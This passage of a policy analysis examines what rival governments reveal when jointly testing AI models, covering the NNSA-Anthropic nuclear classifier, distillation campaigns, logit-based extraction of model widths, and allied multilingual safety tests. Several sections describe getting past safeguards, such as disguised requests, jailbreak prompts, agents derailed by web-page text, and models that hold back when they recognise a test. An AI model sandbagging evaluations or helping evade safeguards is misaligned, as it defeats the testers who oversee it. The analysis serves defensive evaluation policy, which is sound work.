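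OpenAI's work on the puzzle games is a harmless example of how a developer can use a test to improve a model's performance. Its researchers did not understand why the score was low, so they read the model's attempts, found the problem, changed two settings and ran the games again. A laboratory trying to build a better hacking model could do the same with a good hacking test.

The marking software may be worth more to such a laboratory than the questions. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and a second program, trained to judge solutions, submits the one it rates highest. On a mathematics benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing the training compute more than 26-fold, although answering took about 200 times as much computation. Whoever held a reliable automatic marker for a dangerous subject could likewise generate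 many answers and keep the ones it accepted, or train a model on them. Two governments that agree to share questions in a sensitive field should therefore decide separately whether to share the marker, and should usually withhold it.

A state with its own specialists needs the marker less, because they can judge the answers themselves. The marker would be most useful to a group that has a capable model but no experts, so the greater danger may be that one of the two governments lets it leak. Thurnherr notes that leaked results could also point competitors or malicious actors towards research they had not thought promising.

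Developers can use a test as a target for as long as it separates better models from worse ones, so sharing a hard test does damage for longer than sharing an easy one. The effect is welcome in safety tests, where Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers' habit of chasing benchmark scores could be put to good use. For example, neither country would lose if American and Chinese companies competed for the lowest rate of invented legal citations.

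### What the choice of questions reveals

Governments are open about the general subjects they worry about, so a rival learns almost nothing from hearing that Britain is concerned about biological weapons. UK AISI has published results for hacking, chemistry and biology, and for skills that would help an AI system copy itself to other computers or speed up AI research. For chemistry and biology, it tests models on laboratory protocols and compares them with people with doctorates.

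More detailed questions reveal more about the testers. If a hacking test includes one manufacturer's control equipment, the model's owner may guess that the testers' own power stations depend on it, or that their intelligence service has found a way into it. The owner can also draw inferences from which subjects come up repeatedly and which never appear.

Marking can be even more revealing. Suppose the published literature agrees on the answer to a technical question, a model gives that answer, and the testers mark it wrong. The model's owner now has reason to think the literature is mistaken and the testers know better. The testers could avoid this by reporting only a total score, but the owner would then have to trust their marking.

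Public facts can reveal a secret when combined, so checking each question against public sources is not enough. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), recalls that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The American government classified his work. Officials who approve a set of questions therefore have to consider what the whole set reveals.

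This harm can last longer than any of the others. Knowledge of a software flaw loses most of its value once users install the patch, but a disclosure about the physics of nuclear weapons cannot be fixed this way because the physics does not change.

### How the American nuclear agency shared part of what it knew

The best documented case of testing a commercial model against classified knowledge is the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave) in a top secret environment in April 2024, and later moved on to a newer model. These experts, who knew the secrets, asked the questions and judged the answers themselves. Neither side has published what Claude was able to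 do.

Anthropic says that after a year of this, the agency wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

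The two sides also needed a way to check the classifier. The agency had to protect classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

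The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and other reports rounded this to 96%.

Readers can also work out the rough makeup of the test set from these percentages. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so 3.8% of the whole set must equal 5.2% of the weapons prompts, and about 73% of the set therefore concerned weapons. If the set had 300 prompts, about 220 concerned weapons and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11. Finding no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is still compatible with an actual false alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate matters in real use, where worrying conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are worrying. With a false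 alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 95 correct ones.

Real conversations did turn out to be harder to classify. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East, though a further step that reviews flagged conversations in groups identified these as harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the project well and gives no error rate for real traffic.

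Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the promise that Claude will not help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is pointless. Phillips's design partly answers her, because he produced it without access to secrets. But a sketch on paper is far from being a weapon, and the agency's unpublished results are the only direct evidence of how much Claude could help.

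The classifier detects only whether someone is asking about weapons, whereas a joint evaluation would also have to measure how much a model knows about them. The agency was able to share a description of suspicious conversations, but it kept its judgement of the model's answers inside the secure environment.

### Why the same step is harder across a border

Whether an item is safe to put on such a list depends on who will read it. Anthropic does not design nuclear weapons, so its staff could probably infer little beyond what was on the list. Chinese weapons scientists could compare the same list with their own knowledge and notice what the Americans had included, left out or described vaguely. An American agency would have to write a much less revealing list for them, and a classifier built from it would probably make more mistakes.

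The repeated checking is also riskier with a rival. Each label is a yes-or-no answer from someone who knows the secrets. A partner who chooses the prompts carefully can make each answer rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten answers could single out one possibility among 1,024. The agency could prevent this by choosing all the prompts, but the partner could no longer test the cases that worried it. Giving the partner the finished classifier would be worse, because the partner could try as many prompts as it liked.

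If nuclear experts from both countries labelled the prompts, their disagreements would also reveal information. When the Americans marked a prompt dangerous and the Chinese marked it harmless, the Chinese would learn that they might have missed something.

American law adds another obstacle. Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials treat some knowledge about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. The agency could work within this rule because it was dealing with an American company in a secure environment that the American government controlled, but two rival governments have no secure environment that both trust.

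Even at home, the arrangement depended on politics, and an arrangement with China would be exposed to the politics of both countries. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over how the armed forces could use it (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that a week later the Department of Energy, the nuclear agency's parent department, was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

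Rival states could still copy the procedure. Each nuclear agency could write a list for its own country's companies, and the two governments could then compare how they built and checked their classifiers. Anthropic has already published the main steps, so this comparison would reveal little as long as neither government shared its list or labelled prompts with the other.

### How much is already public

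Much of what testers know is already public, including tests that give any developer a hacking score to aim for. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025, and a guide to analysing records of agents' behaviour, published that October. Chinese laboratories already use published tests from abroad. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, measures hacking ability with exercises from CyBench, which American researchers released in 2024. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from a laboratory that describes itself as "Eastern-rooted", offers an open collection of simulated networks for testing how well AI systems attack them.

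The closer the subject gets to practice, the less has been published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy that names its elicitation techniques, including further training and groups of models working together. The reviewers wanted more detail, such as how much computing power the further training used. Thurnherr says the British and American institutes can safely share evaluation standards and general testing software with allies, but should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. She also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent. Still, if institutes should hesitate to give a method to Canada or Japan, they have more reason to keep it from a rival.

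| What the testers bring | Usually public | Usually kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Published benchmarks, descriptions of private tests | Held-out questions, working copies of private networks |
| Elicitation | General techniques, advice on token limits | Exact settings and training data for dangerous subjects, methods learned from companies |
| Scoring | Markers for published benchmarks | Marking guides and software for weapons-related answers |
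| Knowledge of threats | The broad subjects a government tests | Detailed tasks, classified judgements, the reasons for choosing a task |

The argument that the methods are already public is therefore strong for general techniques and much of hacking, but weak for anything that depends on classified knowledge. Even when the methods are public, a rival can learn which ones work. If a team has tried 30 published techniques on a difficult task and found two that help, using only those two in front of a rival can save the rival months of work. Testers can avoid this by agreeing on the methods with the other side beforehand and using nothing else, but the resulting score may understate what the model can do.

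## What the model's owner gives away: outputs, ability levels and weak points

When a government lets a rival state's experts test a domestic model, the experts leave with samples of its output. They also learn how capable the model is, where it fails and perhaps something about how its developer built it. Officials and companies have argued most about the samples, because another developer can train a model on them.

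### Outputs as training material

Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, how much a copy gains depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of copying American AI models, and said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the companies spread their requests over many accounts and resellers to avoid detection.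 *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that the agencies also thought that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying and that the copying had improved China's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

China's commerce ministry denied the claims and said that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments therefore disagree about what happened and about whether distillation is wrong when a competitor does it without permission.

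Most of the published numbers on distillation come from Anthropic. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and the model's reply) to three Chinese laboratories, which allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports larger figures that Anthropic gave in September.

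A joint test would produce far fewer exchanges. If testers gave a model 200 tasks and 10 attempts at each, with 50 exchanges per attempt, the test would produce 100,000 exchanges, or about 0.6% of the 16 million. The table compares this test with each campaign.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | The test's 100,000 as a share (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 67% |
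| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 2.9% |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | 0.8% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 25% |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 0.07% |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 0.4% |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 0.8% |

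The counts depend on Anthropic's own judgement of who was behind each account. In a letter to the US Senate, the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba for April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Its later figure for May to July is five times as large. July may have been much busier, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba since the letter. The counts also do not show how much the copies improved.

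### Why a small test can still leak a lot

The small percentages do not show that a test is harmless. The first DeepSeek campaign was only 50% larger than the test in the example, and Anthropic still thought it worth reporting. Anthropic says that in part of that campaign, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that DeepSeek could use the grades to train its own model.

Exchanges also vary in length. If the model writes 200 tokens each time, the 100,000 exchanges contain 20 million tokens. If it also writes out its reasoning, bringing each reply to 5,000 tokens, they contain 500 million.

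The outputs of a dangerous-ability test are more useful for copying a model's sensitive skills than the outputs available through ordinary accounts. They all concern a few such skills, and they come from a version of the model that rarely refuses. The testers have worked to get its best performance, and the test harness has marked which attempts succeeded. If 30% of 2,000 attempts succeed, the testers have 600 complete records of a strong model carrying out, say, a network intrusion. Someone could then train a hacking model on only those records.

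There is some evidence that copiers look for particular skills. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu took hacking skills from American models to build GLM-5.3. It also reports that the American government's testing centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and the rating alone does not show where the skills came from.

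On the other hand, 200 tasks are not very many. Ten attempts at the same task will resemble one another, and a model trained on them might learn those tasks without improving much at others. Anthropic says that some copiers wanted tens of thousands of different tasks. A rival would probably learn less from 100,000 test exchanges than from 100,000 it had designed for training. How much less is uncertain and may depend on how narrow the skill is.

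The model's written reasoning is a harder problem because both copiers and evaluators want it. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says copiers value it more than final answers because it shows how the model reached them. It can also help evaluators see whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it recognised a test and held back. Withholding the reasoning protects the model but makes a low score harder to interpret.

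Owners' usual defences against copying may not work well during a test. On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data that copiers collected by 90% to 99% (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The company looks for heavy, repetitive traffic aimed at a narrow set of skills, and a thorough evaluation produces the same kind of traffic. The owner would have to exempt the testers from at least some of these checks, and could then no longer use those checks to tell whether the testers were also collecting training data.

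Filters that block harmful requests would not help much either, because someone copying a model can ask for careful data analysis or clean code, and each request looks innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of misuse, and the only case involving the company's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, was distillation.

The owner can therefore ask whether the rival could get similar outputs without the test. It mostly could if the test looks for invented legal citations from a model already on sale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers do, and the alleged campaigns show how much anyone willing to break the rules can collect. The rival usually could not get similar outputs from a version without safeguards, so even a small test of that version gives it something new.

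### What queries reveal about the model itself

Outputs can also contain clues to how a model was built. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on commercial models. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some companies let customers see part of this information, which helps them judge how confident a model is.

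A model may have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but it computes the scores for all of them from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If that list has 2,048 entries, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many prompts a customer sends. A customer who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list, called the model's width. For less than $20, researchers recovered the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, and their entire final layers.

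The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing. OpenAI and Google then made it harder, in part by restricting how customers could combine the features that exposed the scores. The researchers had also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more important model at the time, but agreed not to publish it. Within days, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) put that width at about 4,096. The paper also showed that such data could reveal when a company had changed its model without announcing it.

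This fell far short of stealing a whole model, since the final layer is a small part of one and the width gives only a rough idea of its size. Most joint tests need only the model's text, but testers may also ask for token scores, because these can show that a model is close to a right answer even when it gives a wrong one. An owner who agrees would again expose the model to a kind of extraction that companies have blocked for their customers.

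A model's outputs can give clues to its size and training data. If testers know which chips it runs on, they can guess its size from how fast it writes, though the owner can slow it down to hide this. Models sometimes repeat passages they were trained on, so an unreleased model trained on a company's internal code is riskier to show a rival than one trained on public text.

### What a score tells a rival

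A score can be valuable to a rival that never sees the outputs, because it shows what is achievable. Suppose a laboratory is considering a research programme to give its model a new ability. The programme would cost $100 million and be worth $150 million if it worked. The laboratory puts the chance of success at 50%, so the expected return is 0.5 × $150 million − $100 million = −$25 million, and it does not go ahead. Then a joint test shows that a foreign model trained along similar lines has gained the ability. If the laboratory now puts the chance at 80%, the expected return becomes 0.8 × $150 million − $100 million = $20 million, and the programme is worth funding even though the laboratory still does not know how to do the work.

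A disappointing score can also help rivals. If a company has publicly committed to a new training method and its model does no better than the last one, rivals can avoid spending money on that method.

A model's pattern of successes and failures reveals more than its average score. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks on office networks and 5% on industrial equipment, a rival that fears attack knows which defences to strengthen first. The rival may also infer what the developer trained the model on. Two governments can reveal less by reporting only a broad score range for the whole test, but testers who ran the tasks themselves will already have seen the pattern.

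This information is most useful to a rival before the model's release. Afterwards, customers and independent testers discover much of it within days, and the company usually publishes its own scores. A rival that has the results three months earlier can redirect its researchers or time its own release before the owner's other competitors know them. Thurnherr would not share results from unreleased models even within the network of allied institutes, and would decide case by case whether to share them after release.

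Rivals can react quickly to such information. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic was accusing MiniMax when it gave this account, but the timing is plausible for a laboratory that wants to copy the best model available.

A joint test of an open-weight Chinese model would reveal little new to the United States about the model's outputs, abilities or weak points, because the American centre can already rate such models, as it did GLM-5.3. A joint test of an unreleased American model could reveal a great deal to China.

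### Ways past the safeguards

Safeguard testers look for requests that a model should refuse but answers. The results may show which subjects the filters miss, whether they work less well in some languages, and what kinds of disguise get a dangerous request through. Until the developer fixes these weaknesses, anyone who knows about them can use the model for purposes the safeguards are meant to prevent.

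Companies normally want to hear about such weaknesses, and outside testers report them in confidence. Testers from a rival state have mixed motives. They could find ten ways past the model's safeguards, report nine to the company and give the tenth only to their intelligence service. Intelligence agencies face the same choice when they find a flaw in widely used software, and they do not always report it.

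Query access gives the owner some protection, because the owner can search its own records for successful attacks that the testers did not mention. Searching 100,000 exchanges would require automated review, which might miss the same disguised requests that the filters missed. If the testers hold the weights, the owner has no records to search.

A fix may not end the problem, because the developer may block only the requests that testers reported while similar ones still work, and other models sometimes have the same weakness. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. But attackers also have less need to disguise their requests to such a model, because anyone with the weights can remove most of the safeguards by training it further.

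Tests of behaviour can expose weak points unrelated to dangerous knowledge. Suppose testers find that agents built on a model abandon their task when a web page contains a certain kind of text. Companies use such agents to write software and handle orders, so a hostile government that knew of this weakness could disrupt their work without breaking into their systems. The more widely companies in the owner's country had adopted the model, the more exposed the country would be.

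In joint tests of safeguards, more skilled visiting testers produce findings that are more useful to the developer, but they could also do more harm with any findings they keep. It is safer for each country to look for weaknesses in its own models and discuss with the other how it searched and how quickly developers fixed them.

### Why developers may stop cooperating at home

The companies that own the models would bear most of these losses. In the United States, government review of new models is voluntary, so companies can refuse to take part. A company that suspects its results will reach China can also cooperate less without openly withdrawing. It can deliver a model later, offer ordinary query access instead of a version without safeguards, or answer only the questions that officials think to ask.

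That last response may be the hardest for a government to detect. Thurnherr points out that an institute may not know what information to request, so it depends on companies to volunteer it. She also expects companies that lose trust in an institute to work with it less on standards.

A government could easily lose more than it gained from a joint programme with a rival. Suppose five companies each give their national testing body early access to four models a year, or 20 in total. If two companies withdraw because of the joint programme, the government loses early access to eight models a year. In return, it might examine one or two foreign models, which it could have examined anyway if they are open-weight.

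The companies also compete for the same customers, so developers on both sides have a commercial stake in a joint test, even if the scientists treat it as pure science. Broadband Breakfast reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States, partly because some see it as cheaper and more efficient. If a joint test found it as reliable as an American model, Moonshot could advertise a result backed by two governments. If the test found it dangerous, American companies could cite the result in asking for a ban.

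Chinese companies also worry that American testers who compared a Chinese model closely with Claude or GPT might find signs, such as the same unusual errors, that it was trained on those models' outputs. These signs would not be proof, since much of the internet now contains text generated by American models, but they could support new sanctions, and China's commerce ministry has already threatened to retaliate. This risk, too, applies mainly to models that are not yet public.

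Before offering anything to the other side, a government that wants both kinds of cooperation should agree with its companies on which models it may use and who will see the results. Restricting the first joint tests to models already on sale would remove much of the conflict, because the companies' most valuable secrets concern models they haven't released yet.

### When revealing an ability helps its owner

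Disclosure can also benefit a state, because an ability deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. If a country's models can find and repair software flaws within hours, proof of this might persuade a rival that an attack would fail. Boasting does not have the same effect. Bessent said in September, according to Broadband Breakfast, that China could "never get ahead" of the United States in AI, but Chinese officials had every reason to discount this claim. A test that their own experts had watched would be much harder to dismiss.

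An ability stays useful after a state demonstrates it if the rival can do little to counter it. If a state shows that it repairs flaws quickly, an attacker still has to find flaws that it has missed. But if it shows that its model can break into one type of equipment, the rival can replace that equipment. States therefore have more reason to show general or defensive abilities than attacks that depend on surprise.

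Disclosure can also reassure. Thurnherr describes openness about risks among allies as a confidence-building measure, because it signals that the countries with the strongest models take their responsibility seriously. Between rivals, the most reassuring result would be that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but this is among the hardest to establish because the other side has to believe that nobody held back during the test.

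The history of the "missile gap" shows both effects. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers, and a senior official then announced that the United States was well ahead. The announcement reassured Americans and their allies. But Soviet leaders now knew their bluff had failed, and some historians think this helped persuade them to place missiles in Cuba the following year.

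One formal argument suggests that, on balance, information makes a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins, and more safety means slower progress. For two teams, let Δ be the leader's advantage on the same scale, and let e measure how much each team minds the other winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If both know the gap, the safety that the leader can afford is

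s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 20% if the lead grows to 0.8, or if the lead stays at 0.2 and e drops to 0.25, so less hostility can reduce the danger as much as a larger lead. Averaged over the possible gaps, the danger in this model grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

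The model leaves out the main reason for talks. Its teams choose a level of safety once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Governments that discover they are close in ability could instead agree to slow down together. An accurate result could also reassure a government that had assumed something worse.

The formula is still a useful warning about narrow leads. If the gap between American and Chinese models is about as small as Bessent's estimate of 10% or 20%, it falls in the range where the formula predicts the least caution. A joint test of released models would probably not reduce caution much further, since laboratories in both countries already compare them. A test showing that an unreleased model had suddenly closed or widened the gap would be riskier, because the other government might respond before the two sides had agreed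 on what the result meant.

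## Choosing the subject, the model and the form of cooperation

Two governments planning a test have to decide what to test for, which model to use and how closely to work together. They can exchange methods, test their own models separately under an agreed protocol, test the same open-weight model, let each other's experts query a closed model that is already on sale, or give access to a model before its release. Each of these usually reveals more than the one before. Allied governments have tried most of them, and their experience shows where rivals would have difficulty.

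### Exchanging methods

The two sides can exchange practices, as Bessent said he expected them to, without giving anyone access to a model. Both already have material to share. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, issued a guide to the secure use of AI agents in July 2026 and opened a consultation on a second guide, about developing them, on 18 September, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, has drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests and asked for public comments (NIST, 2026).

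If the talks start from published documents like these, the main risk is that an expert says too much in a meeting. Each side would learn whether the other's experts know the subject, but not whether anyone follows the advice. This form suits governments that have not yet agreed who may see what, as seems to be the case for the United States and China.

The allied network has moved in the same direction. It held three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 but does not appear to have published a fourth. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to compare practices for automated evaluation, and published their first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI.

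### A rule for what to share

Thurnherr proposes a rule for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. An institute first asks whether the information could include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, it shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, it keeps the information from the network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

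She calls the resulting tiers "no brainers", the "gray area" and "high trust" information. A definition of an AI incident is a no-brainer because it contains no company secrets and would not help anyone misuse a model. A detailed evaluation method falls in the gray area because sharing it would let more institutes run the test but could also help a malicious actor draw out the ability the test measures. Access to an unreleased model is high-trust information because a leak could damage the company and the country's lead.

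Even friendly governments have kept discretion over what they share. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* set out plans to share relevant research results "as appropriate".

The rule needs changes before a government can use it with a rival. Thurnherr asks what would happen if information leaked to a competing state, but a rival that takes part in the exchange receives the information directly. An institute that would hesitate over a 5% chance of a leak should treat the leak as certain. Much of the gray area then becomes off limits, and the institute can no longer choose to tell only a trusted ally.

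The benefits also change when the partners are rivals. Thurnherr counts it as a benefit when partner institutes get better at testing, because they can share the work. A government would welcome its rival's institute getting better at containing agents, but probably not at drawing out dangerous abilities. The rule also needs a third question, about what the information would reveal to the rival about the sender's own fears and defences.

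The middle column of this table follows Thurnherr. The last column adapts her examples to a rival, which she did not do herself.

| Information | With the allied network | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions, testing standards | Share by default | Share |
| General testing software | Share by default | Share if it is already public |
| Results for a released model | Case by case | Share for open-weight models and ordinary subjects |
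| Forecasts of what future models will do | Case by case | Share broad conclusions at most |
| Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Case by case | Withhold |
| Results from an unreleased model, or access to it | Withhold, except perhaps from close allies | Withhold, with a possible exception for weights about to be published |
| Reports of break-ins at AI companies | Withhold, except perhaps from close allies | Withhold, apart from agreed emergency warnings |

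Her categories are broad, as she acknowledges, and results on one topic can be far more sensitive than results on another. She also warns that institutes which share everything may come to rely on the same methods, so that nobody notices a flaw in them. Rivals are unlikely to share that much, and their separate methods could help them check each other's results.

### Separate tests under an agreed protocol

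The two governments agree on a protocol and a format for reporting results. Each then tests its own country's models with its own questions and shares only the scores. Neither sees the other's questions or model outputs.

This form suits subjects whose questions are too sensitive to show. One example is DualChem, which tests chemistry knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected its 600 held-out questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale has run the test on roughly 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best scored about 67%. American officials could explain this design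 without showing any of the questions, and a Chinese institute could write 600 of its own.

The scores would not be directly comparable, because one set of questions might be easier. The two sides could partly correct for this by each running its own set on the same open-weight model. Suppose this reference model gets 40% on the American questions and 60% on the Chinese ones, while an American closed model gets 60% on the American set and a Chinese closed model gets 75% on the Chinese set. The Chinese model's score is 15 points higher, but the two models are about equally good if we compare their odds of a right answer with those of the reference model. The American model's odds are 2.25 times as high (1.5 ÷ 0.67), and the Chinese model's are twice as high (3 ÷ 1.5).

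The correction works only if both sides get the same performance from the reference model, which is difficult to achieve. It also assumes honest reporting, and neither government can check that the other used the questions it described. Separate tests therefore build little trust on their own. They are most useful when two governments want to get into the habit of testing and reporting but do not yet plan to act on the results.

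### Testing the same open-weight model

When both sides test the same open-weight model, each can repeat the other's work on its own computers. The model's weights are already public, so the partners mostly reveal how skilled they are and any private questions or methods they bring. The network relied mainly on such models in its joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
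| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, knowledge questions in 14 languages | Three public benchmarks |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | About 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| February 2025, second part | Mistral Large | Hacking | 800 attempts at public tasks, 130,000 answers to a French test |
| July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, names withheld | Fraud and leaks of private information by agents, in nine languages | 156 tasks per language |
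| July 2025, second part | Two open-weight models, names withheld | Hacking | 119 public tasks, usually ten attempts at each |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise to find out how well they could work together. They deliberately chose easy public tests, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On school mathematics problems, Singapore at first reported a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, although both had given the model the same worked examples. The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found that their software differed in how it read the answers and how much it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so testing errors accounted for more than 60% of the mistakes Singapore had first attributed to the model.

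The reading test produced a wider gap, and no bug explained it. Its scores combine how much of the correct answer a model gives with how little else it includes. Britain measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the model's instructions.

These institutes were friendly and their experts met every week, yet their results still differed by more than nine points on a public test of a public model. An American and a Chinese team should expect at least as much disagreement on a first attempt, and they should agree beforehand that a mismatch is not evidence of cheating.

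The partners also need a subject on which they can safely share enough to find out why their scores differ. The allied teams found the error in the mathematics scores by reading each other's code and records. Rivals could do the same with school mathematics, but the records of a hacking test contain successful attacks and the methods that produced them. If the partners cannot show each other such records, they may never find the cause of the difference.

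#### What the larger exercises found

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models handle harmful requests as well in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language at the participating institutes marked the answers. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to check whether the computing set-up affected the results.

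*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, without identifying which was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where English did worse. An automatic marker disagreed with human markers on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. The automatic marker often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

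For the hacking part, Britain ran 40 public exercises from Cybench ten times each in English and Korean. It also ran a test of 13,000 prompts that France had developed for internal use (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Rivals would find it much harder than allies to share an internal test. This time the partners agreed on prompts and software beforehand, and they spent less time reconciling results afterwards.

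The third exercise tested agents on tasks in which they could commit fraud or leak private information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The larger, closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller, open-weight one in about 23%. With 156 tasks and only one run, each language's score has a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points, so most of the differences between languages are hard to interpret. The automatic markers were also less reliable than before, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the marker.

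Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the hacking part, with two open-weight models. The choice of benchmark affected the results most, while removing one of an agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. Results became steadier over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that. On the harder tasks, the testers could compare token limits for only one model, and raising its limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped. Later British tests found that stronger models gained a great deal from higher limits, so testers should recheck such settings with each new generation of models.

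The United States was not among the testers in the third exercise, although the hacking part used CAISI's version of Cybench. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, American officials attended the network meeting that month where members published the findings. China was not involved either, but 31 of the tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The network did not have to negotiate with anyone to use them. Public test questions already circulate between the two countries, and a joint test could use them without revealing anything.

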